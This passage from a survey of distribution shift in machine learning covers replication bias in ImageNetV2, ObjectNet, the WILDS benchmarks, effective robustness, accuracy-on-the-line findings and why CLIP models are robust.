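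accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If σ = 1 and μ rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with skill 1 drops from 76% to 64%, and that of one with skill 1.5 drops from 86% to 76%. The ranking stays the same and the better classifier loses less, without any overfitting. But the example also weakens the argument from the slope, because harder images alone give a slope of about 1.3 here. A measured slope of 1.11 is therefore compatible with some overfitting by the later models.

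### Noise in the selection

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching step was flawed. They compared it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

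The selection frequencies were also noisy, because each came from about ten workers. ImageNet's photographs had already passed one screening, whereas the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A Flickr photograph that 75% of workers selected is therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same score to be a mediocre picture that scored high by chance.

In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues assume that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. If n workers judge each image, the true frequencies in the "matched" set are a mixture:

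n/(n + α + β) · ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Flickr's distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture still comes from the unscreened Flickr distribution. Adding workers reduces this share, to 9% with 40 workers, but never to zero.

They then repeated the measurement with 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both averages probably rose because the new study screened its workers and paid them more. But the workers couldn't tell which set a photograph came from, so these changes don't explain well why the order reversed. The original data provided similar evidence. When Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

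The remaining step was to estimate how accurate the models would have been on ImageNetV2 if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the images by the new measurements cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This estimate still contains some of the same bias, because frequencies measured with 40 workers are still noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction that extrapolates from how the estimate changes when one worker's answers are left out, lowered the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies lowered it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this last estimate, selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

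The correction also changed the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the data no longer show that later models lose less. Part of the remaining 3.6 points could therefore be overfitting, but it could also be more selection bias. Engstrom and colleagues did not model the tendency of some workers to accept almost anything, and they note that the old photographs have now passed two screenings, years apart, while the new ones have passed only one.

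The models still misclassify just as many of ImageNetV2's photographs, but the correction makes the result less alarming because it attributes a large part of the drop to the new test having more pictures that people were also unsure how to label.

### People on the same two test sets

If the new images are harder, people might also do worse on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this with five trained labellers in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, a study co-written by all four researchers behind ImageNetV2. The labellers first annotated 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, allowing more than one label per image, and then took the full 1,000-category test. Their accuracy was the same on both sets, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five labellers. On the 590 object categories, humans outperformed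 the best model by 4% on ImageNet and 10% on ImageNetV2.

This can be reconciled with Engstrom and colleagues' result. Selection frequency measures how readily workers accept a picture while going through a grid of 48, and a trained person with more time can still classify an unclear picture correctly. So the selection of images can explain most of the drop even if a better classifier would have avoided it. Five people are a small sample, though, and they had unusual preparation.

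Many photographs show more than one object, but ImageNet gives each image only one label, so a model that names a different object in the picture gets no credit. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, a 2024 paper on relabelling ImageNetV2, found that 23.85% of the dataset's images have two valid labels and another 24.03% have more than two. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop to images with multiple valid labels, which it found to be more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original.

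Estimates of how many of the original ImageNet images have more than one correct label vary widely. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that models still make on ImageNet, cites estimates of roughly 20% and 40–60%. Extra labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy, since Shankar and colleagues allowed for them and the models still did worse on the new test set.

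### ObjectNet: ordinary objects in unusual positions

Barbu and colleagues introduced ObjectNet in 2019 as a test set that deliberately differs from ImageNet. Mechanical Turk workers used a phone app to photograph everyday objects against varied backgrounds and from different angles. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, and its creators reported that leading models scored about 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

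Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected to how the ObjectNet evaluation used the labels. An ObjectNet photograph often shows several things, but its label names only one. Borji drew a box around the labelled object and gave the models only that part of the picture. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the published results. When he used his own code to test both the full and the cropped pictures, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

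The larger improvement starts from a lower base, because Borji's models did worse on whole photographs than those in the original study. He suggests this may be because he did not use data augmentation, which here means running a model on altered copies of an image. He calculates that ObjectNet would remain harder than ImageNet even if a box added 25 points to the best published scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of image models pretrained on large collections, also reports a solid improvement from cropping.

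So the original figure of 40 to 45 points combines the difficulty of unusual views with that of knowing which object to name. The cropped score has its own bias, because a person has already found the object and drawn a box around it, which nobody would do in a warehouse or a kitchen.

### WILDS: new hospitals, cameras and continents

Both test sets so far contain photographs of everyday categories and test nobody's actual application. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists to assemble ten datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and farming. They mostly reused existing data and divided it so that the test examples came from other hospitals, cameras, countries, years or users than the training examples. They then trained standard models by empirical risk minimization. Three of the datasets show how different these shifts can be:

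| Task | Source of the test data | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify animals (iWildCam) | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find heads of wheat (GlobalWheat) | New continents | 63.3 | 49.6 |

Camelyon17 consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The researchers trained the model on data from three hospitals and used a fourth to decide when to stop training. Accuracy at the fourth was 84.9%. They tested on the fifth, which they had picked because its slides looked the most distinctive. The main difference between hospitals is probably how they stain the tissue. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and the researchers could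 not reliably tell from the training data which runs would do well.

iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-activated cameras. The label is one of 182 classes, including "empty", which accounts for about a third of the images. Its scores are macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of its photographs that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications that are right, and macro F1 averages this over species, so a rare cat counts as much as an empty frame. By that measure the model lost 16 points on new cameras. Its ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. An ecologist looking for endangered animals would care about the 16 points.

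In GlobalWheat, the model draws boxes around heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The training pictures come from Europe and the test pictures from Australia and North America. Accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total number of correct boxes, missed heads and false boxes.

Shifts can also make each other worse. One model was trained to classify land use in satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Its accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for a model also trained on some of the later images. Koh and colleagues report that the difference between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years than the training images.

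### Is the new place unfamiliar or just harder?

The performance gap defined earlier subtracts a model's score at hospital B from its score at hospital A. Koh and colleagues object that this confuses two things. B's patients may be unlike those the model learned from, or they may simply be harder to diagnose. Separating these requires a model trained on B's own patients:

| | Tested at A | Tested at B |
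|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's patients | 91% | 80% |
| Trained on equally many of B's patients | | 84% |

If acc(A→B) means the accuracy at B of a model trained at A, then

acc(A→A) − acc(A→B) = [acc(A→A) − acc(B→B)] + [acc(B→B) − acc(A→B)]

11 points = 7 points + 4 points

Of the 11-point gap, seven points come from B's harder patients and only four from training the model elsewhere. A method that removed the entire effect of the shift would still leave the model at 84%. The gap can also understate the effect of the shift. If a model trained at B scored 95% there, the shift would account for 15 points, more than the whole gap, because B's patients would be the easier ones.

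A hospital needs the 80% figure to decide whether the model is good enough, and the comparison with 84% to decide whether local training data would be worth the expense.

The full comparison needs as many labelled examples from the new place as from the old, and none of the WILDS datasets had enough. Where they could, Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training data with examples from the new place and tested on the remaining examples from there. This probably understates how much the shift lowers performance, since the model must still learn both places.

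A model trained on European pictures of wheat scored 77.1% on other European pictures and 51.2% on the test pictures, an apparent loss of 25.9 points. The researchers then moved half of the test pictures into the training set and removed an equal number of European ones. On the remaining half, a model trained on the mixed set scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the European model. This gap was 13.7 points, so nearly half of the apparent loss came from the test fields being harder.

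The benefit of local pictures varied widely between fields. They raised accuracy by 1.2 points in Saskatoon, Canada, and by 31.0 points in one set from Maricopa, Arizona. Even with that gain, the model reached only 48.9% on the Arizona set, where the light was harsh and leaves hid some of the wheat.

RxRx1 is a set of microscope images in which the model must identify the genetic treatment that cells received. Accuracy was 35.9% on familiar laboratory batches and 29.9% on new ones, but this 6-point gap understated the loss. Adding images from the new batches to training raised accuracy on those batches to 39.8%, so the shift had lowered it by about 10 points. The new batches contained slightly more of a cell type that the model classified more accurately.

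The 93.2% accuracy for Camelyon17 in the table was measured on slides from the training hospitals, so the fifth hospital's slides could be harder. But when Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into training, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides.

The largest gap in WILDS, 36.2 points, is between a toxic-comment classifier's average accuracy (92.2%) and its accuracy on the worst group (56.0%), where the groups depend on which demographic identity a comment mentions. Both figures come from the same model and test set, so the gap measures how unevenly errors are spread across groups rather than a drop in accuracy on comments from a new website or a later year.

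### Which shifts become benchmarks

WILDS only includes datasets with a large performance drop, so its ten datasets can't show how often a change of place or time hurts performance. Koh and colleagues also report on data they left out, where many shifts between product categories, years or users in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest drops. They also list object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations among the shifts that caused no drop.

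Another task used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training a model on the groups or places with the worst results did not help. Black and Hispanic pedestrians, for whom the predictions were worst, made up more than 90% of the stops, so a shortage of training examples could not explain the poor predictions. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing had made the records for these groups noisier. An evaluator who looked only at the difference in scores could easily have attributed it to distribution shift.

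To learn how common harmful shifts are, researchers would have to sample deployed systems without first checking which ones fail.

The scores above are also old. The ImageNetV2 study tested models from 2018 and earlier, and the WILDS image classifiers used ResNet and DenseNet, designs from 2016 and 2017. These gaps therefore don't estimate how far a current model's score would drop.

A high score from a newer model would be harder to interpret, too. These test sets are public, and a developer who collects training pictures from the web may have included the test photographs or many similar ones. *Big Transfer (BiT)* reports its largest model's results both on full test sets and with duplicates removed, but this check requires access to the training data, which outsiders usually lack. Removing duplicates also doesn't address similar photographs, such as others from the same camera trap. A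 model trained on those is in much the same position as the wheat model that was trained on half the test pictures, and its score is weak evidence of how well it would do with a new camera.

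## Comparisons of many models on the same shifts

One model's drop on a new test set can't show whether its training method made it more robust, because there is nothing to compare the drop with. In 2020, Taori and colleagues supplied a comparison. They collected 204 trained ImageNet classifiers and ran them in 213 test conditions, which came to about a billion predictions. Of these models, 78 were standard: their developers had used the usual ImageNet training set and made no special attempt at robustness. Another 86 came from research on robustness, and 30 had learned from much more data than ImageNet contains. (These counts add up to 194.)

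### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues judge whether a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75%, or from 90% to 76%, is unusual by asking what a standard model with the same accuracy before the shift would score after it.

Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected result:

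ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To find β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. They then fitted a straight line to the standard models:

logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b

A line fitted to plain percentages could predict accuracies above 100%, which this one can't.

The paper gives no baseline for its two example models, so the one used here is invented. With w = 1 and b = −ln 2, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. For a standard model with 80% accuracy, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers accuracy to 66.7%. For one with 90% accuracy, they fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which lowers accuracy to 81.8%.

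| | Standard test | Shifted test | Expected (invented) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| Second model | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

Given their accuracy before the shift, the first model is robust and the second is fragile, although the second is still slightly more accurate after the shift.

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. Suppose an engineer made the first model by applying a robustness method to an ordinary model that scored 90% and 81.8%. The method raised ρ from 0 to 8.3, but people who use the model on shifted data now get 75% accuracy instead of 81.8%. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness:

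τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f′ is the model with the method and f is the same model without it. In this case τ is −6.8 points.

A positive τ isn't enough either. If a method raises ordinary accuracy from 80% to 90% and shifted accuracy from 66.7% to 81.8%, τ is +15.1 percentage points and ρ is zero. Users benefit, but they would have benefited as much from any other change that raised ordinary accuracy to 90%. Taori and colleagues count a robustness method as useful only if both numbers are positive.

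### Few models leave the line

On ImageNetV2, the line accounts for nearly all the variation among standard models, with an r² of 1.00. The fit is also close on ObjectNet (0.95) and on single frames from one collection of videos (0.95), but looser on a second video collection (0.83), whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Newer designs were more accurate than older ones, but their gains on the shifted data were mostly what the line predicts from their higher ImageNet accuracy.

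Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on a lot more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. NoisyStudent, which used 300 million images from a Google collection, had 1.1: its accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a drop of 8.6. Another model trained on the same 300 million images scored slightly below the line, at −0.23, so dataset size alone does not explain the gains.

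Taori and colleagues also cut ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its images, or to 125 of its 1,000 categories. The resulting models were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but they stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies, so their effective robustness did not change.

### Does protection against noise and attacks carry over?

Engineers can produce noisy or attacked images far more easily than they can collect new photographs, so it would help if robustness to those images carried over to new photographs. Taori and colleagues compared the nonstandard models' effective robustness on synthetic tests with that on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for attacks. Some individual corruptions, including changes in brightness, correlated better with the natural shifts, but training on images with altered brightness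 did not substantially improve effective robustness on new datasets.

The video tests, which score a model on the worst of several nearly identical frames, gave a different result. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered by an attack, raised effective robustness by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. Some transfer is unsurprising, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do an attacked image and its original. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was the better choice on the first collection, even for the worst frames. NoisyStudent was the only model trained on extra data that combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on these tests.

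Hendrycks and others (2021) got more encouraging results with DeepAugment, a method that trains a model on heavily distorted copies of its training images. It improved accuracy on ImageNet-R, their test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with another augmentation method. One adversarially trained model passed both of their tests, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

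The two findings are compatible, but "little transfer" is too broad a summary of them. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs much like those in ImageNet, whereas a bronze sculpture of a dog has a dog's shape but not its fur. A method that makes a model less dependent on texture could therefore help a lot with sculptures and hardly at all with ImageNetV2. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the gains doesn't prove it.

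Protection against attacks can also make a model worse at handling natural shifts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show why with a linear model that predicts y from features x using weights θ. If an attacker can change x by any δ of size at most ε, the worst squared error is

max (y − ⟨x + δ, θ⟩)² = (|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)²

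where ⟨x, θ⟩ is the model's prediction and ‖θ‖ is a measure of the size of the weights. Adversarial training minimizes the average of this quantity, so it favours small weights.

Suppose one feature is an animal's shape and the other is its background, a shortcut that usually agrees with the shape. A model can put a weight of 1 on shape, or 0.5 on each. If the attacker's limit is on the straight-line distance between x and x + δ, then ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. This is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second, so spreading the weight reduces the attacker's effect by 29%. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any single feature, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models, so the shortcut brings no advantage. Moayeri and colleagues found that this second kind of attack pushed the model towards the shortcut only when the shortcut's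 values were on a larger scale than the real feature's, which lets the model use the shortcut with less weight.

They also evaluated 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five datasets, including ObjectNet. These classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, especially after training against attacks limited by straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Two of the datasets are synthetic, so at most three can provide evidence of harm under natural shift. The reliance on backgrounds also fits the video results, since the background barely changes from one frame to the next.

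### The line in other tasks

ImageNetV2 was a deliberate copy of an existing test set, which might be an unusually orderly kind of shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere, with more than 3,000 trained models. In place of the logit they used the probit, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has a similar effect. Some of their results were:

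| Training data and shifted test set | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on a rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on pictures taken from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, tested on the worst region in later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs, new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

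On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. In the camera-trap results, however, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and an R² of 0.536 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

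The Ben-David bound is too loose to explain so narrow a line, but Recht and colleagues' model of image difficulty predicts one. It gives a classifier of skill s an accuracy of Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where μ and σ² describe the difficulty of the images. Applying the probit to the accuracies on two test sets and eliminating s gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = √((σ₁² + 1)/(σ₂² + 1)) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

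This is exactly a straight line on the probit scale, assuming each classifier has a single skill that counts equally on both test sets. Mania and Sra explained the trend by a related condition, that a weaker model is rarely right about an example that a stronger model gets wrong.

That condition seems to fail for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

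### When a higher score at home means a lower score elsewhere

The portable-scanner example shows how the line could slope downwards. Following the scanner gives 95% accuracy at hospital A and 50% at B, while following the shadow on the lung gives 80% at both. Suppose a model follows the scanner for a random share t of patients and the shadow for the rest:

accuracy at A = 80% + 15t points

accuracy at B = 80% − 30t points

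A model with t = 0.2 scores 83% at A and 74% at B. With t = 0.8, it scores 92% and 56%. If models differ only in t, accuracy at B falls two points for every point gained at A, but if they differ mainly in how well they read shadows, accuracy rises at both hospitals together. The relationship between accuracy at A and at B therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on the hospitals.

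Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed downward slopes for this reason. They took ten neural networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were slightly more accurate at the training hospitals were less accurate at the new one. The slope became much clearer when they trained 24 copies of the last layer together and penalized them for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of models. Some of these models also fell on a rising line, which suggests that accuracy at the new hospital improves up to a point and then declines.

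They then plotted all ten networks on one chart, using only the ordinary versions with ten passes of training. The downward slopes disappeared, and the models formed a vertical line, with nearly equal accuracy at the training hospitals and very different accuracy at the new one. A large study by Wenzel and others (2022) had reported this pattern, as well as rising lines, flat lines and shapeless clouds, but no trade-offs.

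Using standard training methods, Teney and colleagues also found some inverse correlation in four of five other datasets. They conclude that this matters for model selection, because developers usually keep the version that scores highest on held-out data from the training source. In the scanner example, this rule selects t = 1, the worst possible model for hospital B.

They concede that it is hard to estimate how often this happens. The clearest slopes came from a method designed to produce unusual models, which differed only in their last layer. These results are good evidence that the reversal exists in real data, but weak evidence that a typical developer will run into it. The trade-off is also avoidable, since other methods that build in more knowledge of the task have beaten all of these models on both sets of Camelyon17 slides.

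### Reversals inside a rising average

A rising line for a whole test set can also hide a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts directly. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models and recorded which model was right about which shifted example. A program then searched for a subset of S examples by minimizing

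corr(acc_ID, acc_subset) + λ(S − size of subset)²

Here corr is the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset, both in the probit scale, and the second term keeps the subset near the chosen size. Finally, they measured the correlation again using models that had played no part in the search. The largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower were:

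| Shifted test set | Size of subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Animals at a new camera location | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 250 | 6% |

In the X-ray task, models had to decide whether an image showed any abnormal finding. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. Both can be true because better-scoring models can gain enough accuracy on the other 16,433 images to outweigh their losses on the 55,000. A model that is one point less accurate on the 55,000 has to be more than 3.3 points more accurate on the rest to be more accurate overall. A clinic whose patients resembled those in the subset of 55,000 would then be worse off with the higher-scoring model.

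A search through so many examples could find a reversed correlation by chance. Testing on models not used in the search is a reasonable safeguard against this. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the search was not just selecting hard or mislabelled images. The reversal was weaker but still appeared when the search used one family of model designs and the test used another.

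What the subsets represent is less clear. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues call them semantically coherent, but the share of X-rays with one category of pleural finding was 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set, so the subset hardly isolates a distinct type of patient. A correlation of −0.60 measures only how consistently accuracy falls, so the fall could be small. Models trained on captioned images and applied to these tasks without further training showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included both sets or neither.

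In their preprint's abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues called the rising trend "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. In the NeurIPS abstract, they wrote that it "can be" one. The second wording is closer to what a deliberate search can establish, because such a search can find cases without measuring how common they are.

### Why the choice of benchmark matters

Researchers have developed many training methods meant to stop models from using shortcuts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that none did better than carefully implemented empirical risk minimization. Either the methods don't work, or the datasets don't contain the problem the methods address.

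Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. Suppose the type of scanner agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients at hospital B instead of 50%. The scanner rule then scores 95% at A and 90% at B, while a method that ignores the scanner scores 80% at both. The method looks like a failure on this benchmark, although it did what its designers wanted. In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen argues that a test is useful only if the relation between shortcut and label reverses in the new data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. The strong rising line then disappears.

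Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked still showed the rising line. A Stanford HAI article about their work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives an example of why this could matter. In one set of lung images, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tubes would do well on images from another hospital with the same practice but would miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. In an abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building better tests from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an old association.

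Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. A test set that preserves the usual associations may suit a hospital that wants to know how accurate a model will be on ordinary patients elsewhere, but it is the wrong choice for a researcher who wants to know whether a method removes shortcuts. Like WILDS, a collection of only benchmarks without the rising line couldn't show how common the problem is.

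Nearly all of this evidence also comes from images. People in different places usually agree on whether a photograph shows a goldfish, so most shifts in vision are covariate shifts. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), concept shift is common in tabular data because tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. The census model that lacked information on education is an example. Under concept shift there is less reason to expect accuracy on the original and shifted data to rise together, since a model can improve on the original data by learning a relation that doesn't hold in the shifted data.

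Two benchmarks from 2023, WhyShift and TableShift, address this gap. In WhyShift, Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong use tabular data to argue that researchers need a language for describing which kind of shift they are studying. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* points out that tables are the usual form of data for credit scoring and much medical diagnosis, yet shifts in them had received little attention. The 2024 paper on tabular shifts uses 7,650 pairs of places from three datasets, far more than the handful of test sets used in the ImageNet studies.

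### Comparing models that learned from different data

Effective robustness assumes that the standard test set is in-distribution for every model. This was roughly true when nearly everyone trained on ImageNet, but it is not true of CLIP models, which learn from captioned images and can then classify a picture by choosing the category name that fits it best. CLIP models appeared far above the ImageNet line in early studies.

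An invented example shows what can go wrong. One model trains at hospital A and another at hospital C, and both then go to hospital B:

| | Tested at A | Tested at C | Tested at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at A | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Trained at C | 82% | 90% | 80% |

If A is the standard test, the model from C seems remarkably robust because it loses only 2 points, while the other model loses 10. The result is reversed if C is the standard test. The two models perform equally well on B.

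*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found this reversal in practice. It compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The CLIP models were mostly above the line when the standard test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models were mostly above it when the standard test came from YFCC-15M.

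Their correction predicts shifted accuracy from both in-distribution accuracies, x and y, so that the baseline is a plane instead of a line:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(x, y)

Shi and colleagues fitted a plane that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using models trained on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two. On CIFAR-10.2, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points when CIFAR-10 was the only standard, and 0.56 points when both datasets were used. Using both also reduced the average error in predicting a model's shifted accuracy from 2.22 points to 0.95. Shi and colleagues report that the apparent gains of CLIP models diminish as well.

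The correction changes only the explanation of a model's accuracy. If a CLIP model recognizes more objects in a warehouse than an ImageNet model does, the warehouse should still use it, even if its effective robustness is zero. But the result is a reason to doubt that learning from captions makes a model more robust than its ordinary accuracy on both kinds of data would explain.

The method assumes that the two training sources are closer to each other than to the shifted test set, which is easier to defend for sketches than for ImageNetV2. It also requires a labelled test set from each source. Shi and colleagues made the YFCC-15M test set by automatically matching captions to category names, and held those images out of training. An outsider can't build such a test set for a model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

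## Experiments on training data and training methods

Two models usually differ in their training images, design and training method at once, so comparing them can show that one handles a shift better without showing why. An experiment can change one of these factors and hold the rest fixed. Researchers have done this most often for CLIP, because it kept far more of its accuracy on new test sets than earlier models did.

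### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The company collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks on them. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for text.

*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes the training task. From a batch of N images and their N texts, CLIP has to work out which of the N × N possible pairings are real. A batch of four has 4 real pairs and 12 false ones. Training makes the embeddings of real pairs more similar and those of false pairs less similar. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and text j, on a scale from −1 to 1, the loss for image i is

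−ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/T) ]

where T is a scale that CLIP also learns, and each text has a matching loss. Suppose T is 0.1 and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own text and 0.1 to the only other text in the batch. The fraction is then 88% and the loss 0.13.

To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for every category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP chooses the category whose caption is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories.

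In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. The CLIP models also lose much less on sketches, on paintings and sculptures, and on ObjectNet.

### Captions or pictures?

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations: the number of training images, the choice of images, the use of captions in training, the use of captions in testing, and the contrastive loss (the matching task above). The first was already unlikely, since earlier studies had found that models trained on random fractions of a dataset stay on the same line.

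"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of captions using pictures that had both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet comes from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures and this text by CLIP's method, and trained another with the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the class labels. On most shifted test sets, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

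They also ran the opposite test, keeping the pictures in YFCC-15M, a captioned collection, and discarding nearly all the language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M have higher effective robustness than ImageNet models. They started from a network trained only on the pictures, by recognizing altered copies of the same image. They then used a plain text search to find ImageNet category names in the captions of 1.7 million of the 14.8 million pictures, and used those names as labels to train an ordinary classifier. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

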